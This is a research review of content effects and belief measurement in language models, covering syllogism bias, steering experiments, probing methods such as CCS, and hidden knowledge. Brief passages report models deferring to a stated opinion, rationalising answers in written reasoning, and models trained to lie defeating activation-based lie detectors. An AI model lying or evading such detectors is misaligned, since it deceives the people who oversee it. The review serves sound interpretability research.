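What a statement is about can affect how a model judges it, even when the wording and layout are fixed. A content effect occurs when subject matter or plausibility influences a judgement that should not depend on either. For example, a model may accept a bad argument because its conclusion is true.

### True conclusions and valid arguments

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Whether the premises and conclusion are in fact true doesn't matter. Researchers usually test this with syllogisms, which have two premises and a conclusion. This one is valid, but its conclusion is false:

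- All poets were born in Rome.
- Dante was a poet.
- Therefore, Dante was born in Rome.

The premise that every poet was born in Rome is absurd. But if it were true, and Dante was a poet, then Dante would have to have been born in Rome.

The next syllogism is invalid, although its conclusion is true:

- Everyone born in Florence was born in Italy.
- Dante was born in Italy.
- Therefore, Dante was born in Florence.

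Replacing Dante with Petrarch, who was born in Arezzo, shows the mistake. Both premises are still true, but the conclusion is now false, so the premises can't guarantee it.

The questions "Is the conclusion true?" and "Does the conclusion follow?" have opposite answers for both syllogisms, so a model that answers the wrong question gets both syllogisms wrong. When a valid argument has a true conclusion, or an invalid one has a false conclusion, the two questions have the same answer, so confusing them doesn't change the model's answer.

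### Early models compared with people

People make this mistake too. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) cites a 1983 experiment in which people accepted invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions about 90 percent of the time. The researchers gave three kinds of new problems to five models (Chinchilla, three versions of PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5) and, for a later version of the paper, to 985 people in the UK.

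In the easiest task, people and models completed a comparison such as "If seas are bigger than puddles, then puddles are" with either "smaller than seas" or "bigger than seas". In another version, the premise was that seas are smaller than puddles, so the right answer contradicted common knowledge. People and models were nearly always right in both versions, with no significant content effect.

The syllogisms came in 12 groups of four. Each group combined valid and invalid arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions about the same things. The table shows percent accuracy for three of the models, calculated from the published regression results. Guessing would score 50%.

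| Model | Believability supports the right answer | Believability conflicts with it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 75 | 44 |
| PaLM 2-M | 85 | 27 |
| Flan-PaLM 2 | 92 | 50 |

PaLM 2-M scored well below chance on the cases where logic and believability conflicted, so its answers depended mostly on whether the conclusion was believable. People and the other two models also showed a significant content effect. In people and three of the models, the effect came mainly from accepting believable conclusions. Their answers depended more on the logic when a conclusion was unbelievable.

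The results also depended on how the models were asked. Without a correction for how probable each answer was in general, several models called every argument valid. The models whose answers still varied showed the same content effect. Chinchilla was much less biased when it was given all the possible conclusions and had to pick the one that followed.

The third task was the Wason selection task, in which someone has to choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Suppose the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other, and the cards show D, F, 3 and 7. The right choice is D and 7, because a D on the back of the 7 would break the rule. Nothing on the back of the 3 could break it, but many people choose the 3. The task is much easier when the rule is that people who drink alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16.

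Lampinen and colleagues required a choice of exactly two cards, so a random choice was right one time in six. Most people did no better than chance. For the slowest 15 percent of people, the fitted regression estimates accuracy of about 16 percent on arbitrary rules and 38 percent on realistic ones. All five language models also did better on realistic rules, though the difference was only marginally significant for two of them. The models were generally more accurate than the people.

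Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations. The models may have learned the mistakes from human writing, or they may have learned to expect believable conclusions because most text contains them. The experiments could not distinguish between these explanations. The second resembles McCoy and colleagues' proposal that prompt sensitivity comes from word statistics.

### Measuring the effect

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten newer open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They used 1,280 syllogisms about things like labradors, dogs and canines, which covered all 64 combinations of premises. By "plausible" they meant that the conclusion was true in the real world. They measured the content effect as

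$$\mathrm{CE}=\tfrac12\big[(A_{\text{valid, true}}-A_{\text{valid, false}})+(A_{\text{invalid, false}}-A_{\text{invalid, true}})\big]$$

where $A$ is the accuracy on each kind of argument, and "true" and "false" describe the conclusion. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5 32B in percent.

| Argument | Conclusion | Direct answer | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | True | 100.0 | 98.7 |
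| Valid | False | 60.9 | 93.1 |
| Invalid | False | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Invalid | True | 67.5 | 86.7 |

For direct answers, the two differences are 39.1 and 30.5 points, so the content effect is 0.348. With reasoning it falls to 0.095.

Each difference in this formula compares arguments that have the same right answer, so a model that calls everything invalid gets a content effect of zero, as it should. Some other measures lack this property, such as the one in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025), which subtracts a model's accuracy on conflicting cases from its accuracy on the rest. The gap averaged 10.8 points across 14 models, from under 2 points for the best models to 46.9 for the weakest.

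But the counts in their dataset imply that 64 of the 82 non-conflicting arguments and 20 of the 78 conflicting ones were invalid. A model that always answered "incorrect" would score 78 percent on the first group and 26 percent on the second, a gap of 52 points, even though the content had no influence on its answers. The largest gaps may therefore partly reflect a bias toward one answer.

### Validity and plausibility inside the model

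Bertolazzi and colleagues then looked for the cause in the models' activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer while it processes a text. They recorded the activations just before the answer. For each layer, they subtracted the average activations for arguments the model labeled invalid from the average for arguments it labeled valid. The difference is a direction that separates the two verdicts. They computed a second direction the same way from single statements the model labeled true or false.

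The two directions were similar. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two main models. As a check, the researchers compared the validity direction with directions for judging whether a request is harmless and whether one term is broader than another. Those similarities were between −0.17 and 0.13.

Next, while a model was judging validity, they added the plausibility direction to its activations or subtracted it, to push the model towards the opposite verdict. In nine of the ten models, doing this at one or more layers reversed over three quarters of the verdicts. The validity direction could also reverse judgements about whether statements were true.

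In a final experiment, they tried to remove the content effect. They subtracted the average activations on the true-or-false task from those on the validity task, then added 1.5 times the difference to the model's activations while it judged validity. In Qwen2.5 32B, this lowered the content effect from 0.348 to 0.072, so the model's mistakes no longer depended much on whether the conclusion was true. Accuracy hardly changed, rising from 81.6 to 82.2 percent. The researchers chose the layer and multiplier that worked best, so these figures may be somewhat optimistic.

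The interventions are better evidence of causation than a correlation would be, because changing the activations changed the verdicts. But if two directions overlap this much, pushing along one will also push along the other. "True" and "valid" are also close in meaning, so some of the overlap may come from the model preparing similar answers rather than confusing the two concepts.

Combinations of model and prompt with more overlap tended to have larger content effects, by about 0.06 for each 0.1 of similarity. But overlap alone doesn't determine the size of the effect, because having models write out their reasoning greatly reduced it without significantly changing the overlap. Bertolazzi and colleagues don't establish why the overlap exists, but they suspect it arises because valid arguments in the training text usually have true premises.

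Research from 2025 that traced syllogisms through a model's components suggests something similar. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), the researchers found a mechanism that handles the argument's form and other components that add beliefs about the world and can distort the result.

### What reasoning changes

The content effects of the ten models in Bertolazzi's study ranged from 0.06 to 0.42 without written reasoning and from −0.01 to 0.15 with it. Qwen3 32B was an exception to this drop, with an effect of 0.06 in both conditions.

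Step-by-step reasoning doesn't always reduce the bias toward believable conclusions. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models prompted to reason step by step often showed the same bias as when they answered directly, even though the prompt told them to ignore plausibility. The models wrote what looked like logical steps and then justified the believable conclusion.

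Models trained to reason may do better. *DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models revise their beliefs when new evidence contradicts them. On rules that allow exceptions, Qwen3 32B's bias towards its earlier belief was 0.670 in standard mode and 0.008 with extended reasoning. GPT-5.1 scored 0.935 on the same measure, so newer models aren't necessarily free of the bias.

Reasoning models can also err in the other direction, by following the form of an argument when its ordinary meaning matters. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 short arguments of ten kinds, including some on which textbook logic and everyday judgement disagree. Most people would conclude from "You may have cake or fruit" that they may have cake, but textbook logic doesn't allow this step. It does allow the step from "Dante was not born in Rome" to "If Dante was born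 in Rome, there is a blue car outside", which most people would reject.

The four open reasoning models were almost perfect when logic and everyday judgement agreed. When the two conflicted, as in the argument about the blue car, the models nearly always gave the textbook answer. Telling them to consider plausibility, relevance and common sense helped only partly, and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models still followed textbook logic about as often as everyday judgement.

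The textbook answer is defensible when a prompt asks only whether a conclusion follows, but a person who asks whether an argument is any good may want the everyday answer. Ozeki and colleagues found that some ordinary models that wrote out their reasoning gave the everyday answer more often than reasoning models built on the same base.

### Fame and other shortcuts in comparisons

Unlike a syllogism, which contains everything needed to judge it, a factual question depends on what the model has stored. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, found that models often don't use the facts they can state. The researchers asked ten open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters to compare two things numerically, such as the lengths of two rivers or the populations of two cities, and also asked for each number separately.

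For example, the Aldan in Siberia is about 2,270 kilometres long and the Rhine about 1,230. A model might give both lengths roughly correctly and still answer that the Rhine is longer. In the experiment, ranking items by the numbers the models gave was consistently more accurate than asking the models to compare them directly.

Lehmann and colleagues examined three shortcuts that could explain this. A model might choose the more famous item, the one in the position it tends to pick, or the one whose name often appears near words like "longest". Fame is often a good clue, since people hear more about large cities than small ones. The researchers therefore selected pairs in which each shortcut pointed to the right answer exactly half the time, independently of the other shortcuts and of whether the model's own numbers were right.

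The strength of each influence is the model's accuracy when the influence pointed to the right answer divided by its accuracy when it pointed to the wrong one. If a model is right 60 percent of the time when the larger city is also the more famous, and 50 percent when it isn't, the ratio is 1.2. The ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25 for fame and about 1.05 to 1.15 for word associations. Order of mention had a stronger effect than either in every model, with a ratio of almost 2 in Qwen3 1.7B. Having the right numbers mattered more in larger models, where the ratio reached about 1.5.

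For the smallest models, a simple statistical formula based on the three shortcuts predicted the choices better than the models' own numbers did. The 32-billion-parameter models relied more on their numbers when those numbers were accurate or far apart. This explains why Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave more accurate numbers than some much larger models but did worse at comparisons.

A shortcut can be sensible if a model has stored the numbers only roughly. The stated numbers also sometimes changed with the prompt's wording, so they are an imperfect measure of what the model has stored.

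Reasoning raised the Qwen3 models' accuracy by 5 to 9 points, but they still often contradicted their own numbers. In the reasoning that Lehmann and colleagues read, the models often seemed to choose first and then produce numbers to support the choice. Some answers also exceeded the 1,024-token limit.

### Features that stand out more than truth

Fame and order can distort single comparisons. The problem is worse for methods that look for a pattern in unlabelled statements, because the clearest pattern may be unrelated to truth. Canavan and colleagues tested this on three datasets, using prompting methods and probes of a model's activations. Some methods used no correct labels, and others learned from the easier task of judging statements about which of two numbers is larger.

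Llama 3.1 8B had to judge which of two solutions to a school maths problem was correct. In one version, the prompt added, "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by the answer from one of the solutions, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Changing the punctuation of one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. The researchers suggest that the professor's opinion stands out more to the model than punctuation or tense does.

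This resembles sycophancy, except that the opinion comes from a third person. Following it may be reasonable, since professors are usually right about school maths and the prompt didn't indicate that this one was right only half the time. An 8-billion-parameter model that has to answer without working through the problem may have no better evidence. But someone who wants to check the professor's answer needs a verdict that doesn't depend on the professor's opinion.

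The second dataset contained political statements labeled for both factual correctness and political leaning, and the two labels were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the leaning better than the facts, as they should. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, nearly every method's answers still matched the leaning better. The only exceptions were combinations of many probes.

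Missing knowledge may be part of the explanation. Political claims that need a fact-check often depend on obscure figures, while their political leaning is usually clear from the wording. If the model lacks the information needed to check a claim, its answers can't reliably match the facts, and even a weak influence from the claim's leaning would be enough to produce this result.

Missing knowledge is a less likely explanation for the results on the third dataset, because the model had to judge a feature of the text itself, namely whether comments from news sites were sexually explicit. Except for bootstrapped few-shot prompting, every method without correct labels for the task gave answers that matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. The methods did well when the question was about toxicity. So the wording of the question was often not enough to direct them to the right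 feature.

### Confidence without a fact

Some questions have no factual answer. To see whether truth scores would reflect this, Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to maths problems with political value judgements, such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental. A good method should give extreme scores to the maths solutions, since each is right or wrong, and scores near the middle to the value judgements. They measured this as

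$$R=\frac{\frac12\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\frac12\mathrm{Var}(G)+\frac12\mathrm{Var}(P)+\frac14(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2}$$

where $G$ and $P$ are the truth scores for the maths solutions and the political claims, and $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ are their averages. Suppose the averages are equal. If the maths scores have a variance of 9 and the political scores a variance of 1, $R$ is $4.5/5$, or 90 percent. If both variances are 9, it is 50 percent.

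With Llama 3.1 70B, every method that lacked correct labels for the task had an $R$ below 60 percent, though some separated right solutions from wrong ones well, with an AUROC above 0.8. A gap between the averages can also lower $R$. If both variances are 9 but the averages are 6 points apart, $R$ falls to 25 percent, because the method is mainly separating maths from politics. This happened with one kind of probe. Bootstrapped few-shot prompting, by contrast, ranked the maths solutions well but also gave confident verdicts on the political claims.

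The prompt ended with "I think this claim is", which people often follow with a firm opinion. A base model that gives "true" a high probability may be correctly predicting how such a text would continue. In that case, the probability is a poor measure of whether the claim has a factual answer.

### Beyond base models

These tests used base versions of Llama 3.1, from 2024, which answered without written reasoning. Developers normally use human feedback or correct labels to reduce problems such as political bias and deference to stated opinions, so the same prompts might affect a current assistant less. A reasoning model could also solve a school maths problem itself instead of relying on the professor. It is less clear that reasoning would help with the political statements, since it can't supply a figure the model never learned.

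*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measured how much a source's evidence swayed four more recent models (Qwen3 32B and three Claude 4.5 models), each with and without reasoning. Sources that described a specious method had almost no influence, so the models didn't accept everything they read. But impossible statistics swayed them about as much as valid ones, and reasoning didn't change this. The presence of numbers seems to have mattered more than whether they could be right.

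## What a set of answers shows about knowledge

If a model answers Yes when asked whether Dante was born in Florence, that answer alone is weak evidence that it knows where he was born. The wording, the polarity, the order of the options, the user's opinion and the subject matter can all change a model's answer.

### From an answer to knowledge

The step from an answer to knowledge relies on three premises:

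1. The model interpreted the question as the person meant it.
2. The output reports the model's best judgement of the statement.
3. The judgement stays the same when something irrelevant changes.

The first premise fails if the model checks a fact when the user asked about a belief. The second fails if a base model continues a list of questions, or if an assistant gives in to the user. The third fails if the model's answer depends on the order of the options. If all three premises hold, the model has a stable judgement. That judgement counts as knowledge only if it is also true, and not just by luck.

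If a model says Dante was born in Florence however the question is worded, that is close to the best evidence of knowledge that answers alone can provide. But a model could give the same answers by following a rule of thumb, such as assigning every medieval Tuscan poet to Florence. That model would be right about Dante but wrong about Petrarch, who was born in Arezzo. Questions about similar facts with different answers can expose such a rule.

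If the model outputs the wrong answer "Rome" however the question is worded, the wording is probably not causing the error. The model may have learned something false, or it may process the question incorrectly in the same way each time. It may also have stored the right answer but never output it.

Answers that vary but are right on average are harder to interpret. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions in five wordings, and both are right 70 percent of the time. The first gets 70 questions right and 30 wrong in every wording. The second gets half of the questions right in three wordings and the other half right in four. A majority vote over the wordings leaves the first model at 70 percent and raises the second to 100 percent. The average doesn't distinguish between them, so an experimenter has to look at the answers question by question.

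A correct answer under only one of several prompts is the weakest evidence that a model knows a fact. On a yes-or-no question, a model that guesses will often be right under at least one wording. The correct answer is stronger evidence if the experimenter chose that prompt in advance, or if the prompt also works better than the others on similar facts.

### Three readings of unstable answers

A model's answers may be unstable because it has no settled belief and produces a new answer for each prompt. If so, its answers to some prompts should be little help in predicting its answers to others, and no other measurement should reliably recover the right answer.

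Another explanation is that the model has stored the fact but some prompts fail to retrieve it. If so, the right answer should come up more often than equally plausible wrong ones, a better prompt should help with many facts, and methods that don't rely on the model's answers should find facts missing from those answers. This explanation fits the experiments by Sok and colleagues, in which models were more confident continuing from the first token of a correct answer than from an equally probable wrong token.

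The model may also answer as different speakers would. It has learned to continue text by many kinds of writers, and the prompt suggests who is writing. A prompt that resembles an encyclopedia and one that resembles a conspiracy theory forum could lead to different answers about the same event, and both answers could be good predictions of how the text continues. If the model answers this way, prompts that suggest the same speaker should produce answers that agree across many topics, with errors that such a speaker would make.

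In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) tested methods that classify statements using a model's activations. One prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith, who takes questions literally and avoids common myths. With Chinchilla, this prompt raised the methods' accuracy on TruthfulQA. The same instructions without the professor also raised it, so the improvement doesn't require attributing the answers to another speaker.

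More than one explanation can be right for the same model. It may have a stable answer for Dante's birthplace, have trouble retrieving a minor poet's, and answer questions about folk remedies differently depending on who seems to be writing.

### Predicting answers from a single belief

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single degree of belief could account for a model's answers to many different prompts. They gave nine models cases that each posed one of three questions: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the hidden werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social science experiment gave the higher result. Each case came with 16 prompts. One asked for a probability, two for a rating on a five-point scale, and 13 for a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

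They assumed that each case has one hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, and that a higher $z$ makes a decision to act more likely:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{act}_j)}{1-P(\text{act}_j)}=\alpha_j+\beta_j\log\frac{z}{1-z},\qquad \beta_j>0$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is how readily the model acts under prompt $j$, and $\beta_j$ is how strongly its decision depends on the belief. After estimating these numbers on one set of cases, they inferred $z$ for new cases from the answers to some prompts and used it to predict the answers to the others.

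For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. They were much less accurate for weak models. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, the stated probability alone provided over 90 percent of the predictive power of all the other answers together.

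Some of the prompts described the same decision in different ways. One instructed the model to act if the probability was above a third. Another described missing a case as twice as bad as a false alarm, and another offered a bet that would win two points or lose one. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the prompt presented the decision as a bet. The strongest models showed little of this effect.

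These results are evidence against the view that capable models have no settled beliefs, at least in these three areas. But they show only that the answers are consistent with one another. A model's answers could be equally predictable if its beliefs were false, or if it worked out the same estimate from scratch each time.

The belief can also change while a model reasons. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then sampled several probabilities after each. Differences between the pieces of reasoning explained about half of the variation in the probabilities. Testing a reasoning model therefore requires several fresh runs, since a single run may reflect a belief the model formed only in that run.

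### Contrast-consistent search

To look for knowledge without relying on a model's answers, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, developed contrast-consistent search (CCS). It trains a probe on the model's activations without using any correct answers:

1. Write each question twice, once followed by Yes and once by No.
2. Run the model on both texts and record its activations at the last token.
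3. Subtract the average activations of all the Yes texts from each Yes text, and do the same for the No texts. This is meant to remove the difference between the two words themselves.
4. Train the probe to give each text a probability of being true, so that the two probabilities for each question are consistent and confident.

The last step minimises a loss, a number that is lower when the probabilities fit these requirements better:

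$$L=\big[p_+-(1-p_-)\big]^2+\min(p_+,p_-)^2$$

Here $p_+$ is the probability for the text ending in Yes and $p_-$ is the probability for the text ending in No. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Was Dante born in Florence? Yes" and 0.2 to the same question followed by No. The loss is $0.1^2+0.2^2=0.05$. Giving both texts 0.5 would be consistent, but the second term would raise the loss to 0.25. The final score is the average of $p_+$ and $1-p_-$, like the balanced score for a statement and its negation.

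Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, including film reviews, story endings and yes-or-no questions. The table shows the average accuracy (in percent) over five models and its standard deviation (in percentage points) across prompts.

| Method | Accuracy | Spread across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot answers | 62.8 | 6.9 |
| Zero-shot answers, balanced between the two labels | 67.2 | 6.1 |
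| CCS | 71.2 | 3.2 |
| Probe trained on correct answers | 83.7 | 2.4 |

CCS was four points more accurate than the better zero-shot method and about half as sensitive to the prompt. The researchers also put wrongly answered questions before the prompts to induce more wrong answers. This had little effect on most models, but it lowered the zero-shot accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, from 80.4 to 70.9 percent. The accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent, so the misleading text had changed the model's answers without removing the information needed to answer correctly.

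The loss doesn't determine which of the two groups of answers is true, because swapping the groups doesn't change it. In these tests, the researchers chose whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy. Making that choice requires knowing the correct answers, and it means that CCS could never score below 50 percent.

### Whether the probe finds truth

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to be consistent in this way. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can reach zero loss with any division of the questions into two groups. For example, let $h$ be 1 if a question mentions Dante and 0 if it doesn't, and set $p_+=h$ and $p_-=1-h$. The two probabilities always add up to one, and the smaller is always zero, so both terms of the loss are zero. This probe answers Yes to every question that mentions Dante.

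The proof shows that such probes are possible, not that training finds them. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many of its probes separated the two words perfectly. As in the tests by Canavan and colleagues, a feature more prominent than truth made the method fail.

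A stricter consistency test would not solve the problem. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, point out that if $x$ is a statement and $P$ is the property of being commonly believed, then

$$P(x\text{ and }P)+P(\text{not }x\text{ or not }P)=1$$

A probe that detects whether a claim is both true and commonly believed can be as consistent as one that detects only whether it is true. This matters most for true claims that few people believe, because the two probes would disagree on them.

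Levinstein and Herrmann also tried CCS with Meta's LLaMA 30B on simple sentences and their negations. The loss was low, but accuracy was only 50 to 57 percent. In two of the three layers they report, the probe had mostly learned which sentences contained a negation.

Training a probe on correct answers didn't solve this either. In the researchers' tests, such probes correctly classified about 81 to 83 percent of science statements but only 37 to 41 percent of negated ones. When they added the original science statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated science statements rose only to between 53 and 60 percent. The first probes had evidently learned something that correlated with truth only in sentences without "not".

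### When answers and probes disagree

A probe can be right where the model's answer is wrong, and some researchers have compared this to lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined how often the comparison fits, using probes trained on correct answers and two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The table shows GPT-J's accuracy in percent. The last row uses a weighted average of the probabilities from the model's answers and the probe.

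| Method | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answers | 61.8 | 84.1 | 50.4 |
| Probe | 62.5 | 88.6 | 71.0 |
| Both combined | 62.7 | 90.5 | 71.3 |

In most disagreements, either the probe or the model was unsure. Sometimes the model confidently gave a wrong answer while the probe was close to 50 percent. In other cases, each method did better on different questions, so combining them could help. Cases where the model was confidently wrong and the probe confidently right were common only on CREAK, a set of true and false factual claims.

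Even those cases are weak evidence that the model had knowledge that its answers didn't reflect. Liu and colleagues used only one template for CREAK, which produced answers at chance level, and they think a better one probably exists. The probes had also learned from labelled examples, while the models answered without any. After the researchers trained GPT-2 XL itself on correct answers, it scored 6.9 points higher than the probe on SciQ and 4.0 higher on CREAK, but 1.7 lower on BoolQ.

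### Facts that a model almost never states

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, proposed a definition of knowledge that can be applied to both answers and activations. For each question, they take every pair of a right and a plausible wrong answer and compute

$$K=\frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe. The model has hidden knowledge if the probe gives a clearly higher $K$ than any score based on its outputs.

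One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. The question is tricky because BMW has an engine that is also called the B58. Pairing each of the two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") with each of four wrong ones gives eight pairs. When Gekhman and colleagues scored answers by how likely Gemma 2 9B was to write them, the right answer scored higher in only three pairs, because "BMW" was by far the most probable reply. P(True) ranked five pairs correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

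They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. On average, $K$ was 40 percent higher with the probe than with the best output-based score. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama 3 8B. For 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

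These cases support the view that some prompts fail to reach stored facts, and they show why a stable wrong answer doesn't prove ignorance. The probe was trained on other questions, so it can't have memorised the answers. It also had to rank answers to the same question, which is harder than noticing that some questions are easy. But unlike the output-based scores, the probe was trained on labelled examples, which may explain some of the gap. The experiment also used only one phrasing of each question, although the definition covers all paraphrases, so some facts that seemed hidden might have come out with another wording.

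Internal measurements can also fail when a model has learned to give false answers. *Did you lie?*, an evaluation of lie detectors, used 13 reasoning models that its researchers had trained to lie. It reports that every detector based on activations or token probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie.

### Whether models can have beliefs

Saying that a model "judges" or "knows" something assumes that it can have such states. Levinstein and Herrmann discuss two well-known objections to this assumption. Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" that combine words without reference to meaning. Shanahan argued that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because it only predicts sequences of words.

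Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with the means it uses. An investor may care only about profit and still need beliefs about companies. Similarly, tracking what is true could help a model predict text. This argument shows only that models could have beliefs, and Levinstein and Herrmann consider whether models actually have them a largely empirical question. Goldstein and Levinstein also reject the objection that memorisation and shallow shortcuts fully explain what models do.

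Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that researchers who attribute credences, or degrees of confidence, to models usually mean it literally. They find it plausible that models have credences, but think the evidence is inconclusive. They also argue that even if models do have credences, current methods may not measure them.

Their objections apply to truth scores too. An experimenter who pools every way of saying Yes or No and normalises the result still ignores replies such as "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the statement. If two equivalent questions lead to different probabilities, there is no clear reason to treat either probability as the model's credence.

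Stated confidence and repeated sampling have problems too. When a model states its confidence once, the answer is a random draw from several it could have given. The share of Yes answers over many runs depends on the temperature and on whether the system excludes unlikely tokens. Keeling and Street accept that a temperature of 1 with no tokens excluded might not be arbitrary, but they see no established mechanism that would make the answers reflect credences even then.

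One reply is to treat every answer as a noisy measurement, as Smolin and Wilder do, so no single wording has to be correct. Their success in predicting answers is some reason to think the measurements have a common source. However, Keeling and Street ask about a mental state that causes behaviour, while Smolin and Wilder estimate a number that predicts it. Interpretationism is the philosophical view that a system has beliefs if treating it as rational predicts its actions well enough. Someone who rejects that view can accept all of Smolin and Wilder's results and still deny that models believe anything.

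Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs, and propose looking for an internal representation of truth. They would call such a representation belief-like to the extent that it is accurate on facts the model can be expected to know, coherent across rewordings and negations, uniform across subjects, and used by the model to produce its output.

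Their earlier paper illustrates the last standard with an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. Someone could forecast well by reversing the tips, but those forecasts aren't the uncle's beliefs, because he invests according to his own tips. A probe might likewise extract correct answers from activations that don't affect the model's replies. *Inside-Out* doesn't exclude this possibility, because it measures how well the probe ranks answers, not whether the model uses the same information. A more direct test is to change the activations and see whether the answers change, as Bertolazzi and colleagues did with plausibility.

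The evidence on coherence is mixed. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, reports that larger models more often gave consistent answers to related questions. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that models can't report credences that satisfy the basic axioms of probability.

### A combined test for one statement

An experimenter can test several influences at once by trying every combination of them. For the statement that Dante was born in Florence, four wordings, each with a positive and a negated version and two option orders, make 16 prompts. The wordings might include "Was Dante born in Florence?" and "Is Florence the city where Dante was born?". Each negated version asks whether he was born somewhere else, so the right answer is No. The options are either "(A) Yes (B) No" or "(A) No (B) Yes", and the experimenter starts a new conversation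 for each prompt.

For each prompt, the experimenter computes the truth score $T$, the log-probability of Yes minus that of No. A simple model of the scores is

$$T=s\,b_w+y+o\,f$$

Here $s$ is 1 for the statement and −1 for its negation, and $o$ is 1 if Yes comes first and −1 if it comes second. The term $b_w$ is the support for the statement in wording $w$, $y$ is the lean towards Yes, and $f$ is the lean towards the first option. The first option is always A, so $f$ combines the effects of letter and position. The scores in the table are invented.

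| Wording | Statement, Yes first | Statement, No first | Negation, Yes first | Negation, No first | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 1.9 | −0.3 | −1.1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.1 | −0.7 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.9 |

The support in a row is the average of its four scores after reversing the signs of the two negation scores. For the first wording, this is $(1.7+0.9-0.7+0.1)/4=0.5$. Averaging all 16 scores without reversing any signs gives a lean of 0.8 towards Yes. Reversing the signs only where No comes first and averaging all 16 again gives a lean of 0.4 towards the first option.

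The model gives the right verdict in 13 of 16 cases. All three errors occur when the question is negated and Yes comes first, which makes both leans favour the wrong answer. Once the leans are removed, every wording supports Florence. The average support is 1.0, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.73. The 16 answers come from one model and concern one fact, so they aren't independent, and 13 out of 16 is weaker evidence than it would be if they were.

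The experimenter should also run the same prompts with Rome in place of Florence. If the support for Rome is 0.9, the model barely distinguishes the two cities, and its support for Florence is weak evidence of knowledge. If the interface returns only text, the experimenter can estimate the scores from repeated runs, which also show how much the scores vary by chance.

| Pattern | What one can conclude |
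|---|---|
| All 16 answers favour Florence, and the model rejects Rome | The model has a stable, right answer. Similar facts can test whether it comes from a rule of thumb. |
| All 16 answers reject Florence | The tested changes don't explain the error. The model may still have stored the fact. |
| Errors occur only where the leans favour them | The errors probably come from the format, and the corrected support is a better guide. |
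| The model supports both Florence and Rome | The model accepts plausible statements about Dante. This is no evidence that it knows his birthplace. |
| Support is positive in some wordings and negative in others | The average doesn't settle the matter, even if it is right. |
| Only one wording supports Florence | The right answer may be a guess, unless this wording also works better on similar facts. |
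| Support is close to zero throughout | The model has no clear answer in this format. It may still have stored the fact. |

When the support changes sign between wordings, the experimenter should first check that the wordings mean the same thing, then try them on many facts with known answers. If one wording is more accurate across those facts, the others probably fail to retrieve some of what the model has stored. To test whether the wordings suggest different speakers, the experimenter can add a line that suggests who is writing and see whether the answers on many topics change together as that speaker's would. If neither the wording nor the speaker predicts the answers, and a probe trained on other facts does no better than chance on these, the most likely explanation is that the model has no settled belief about them.
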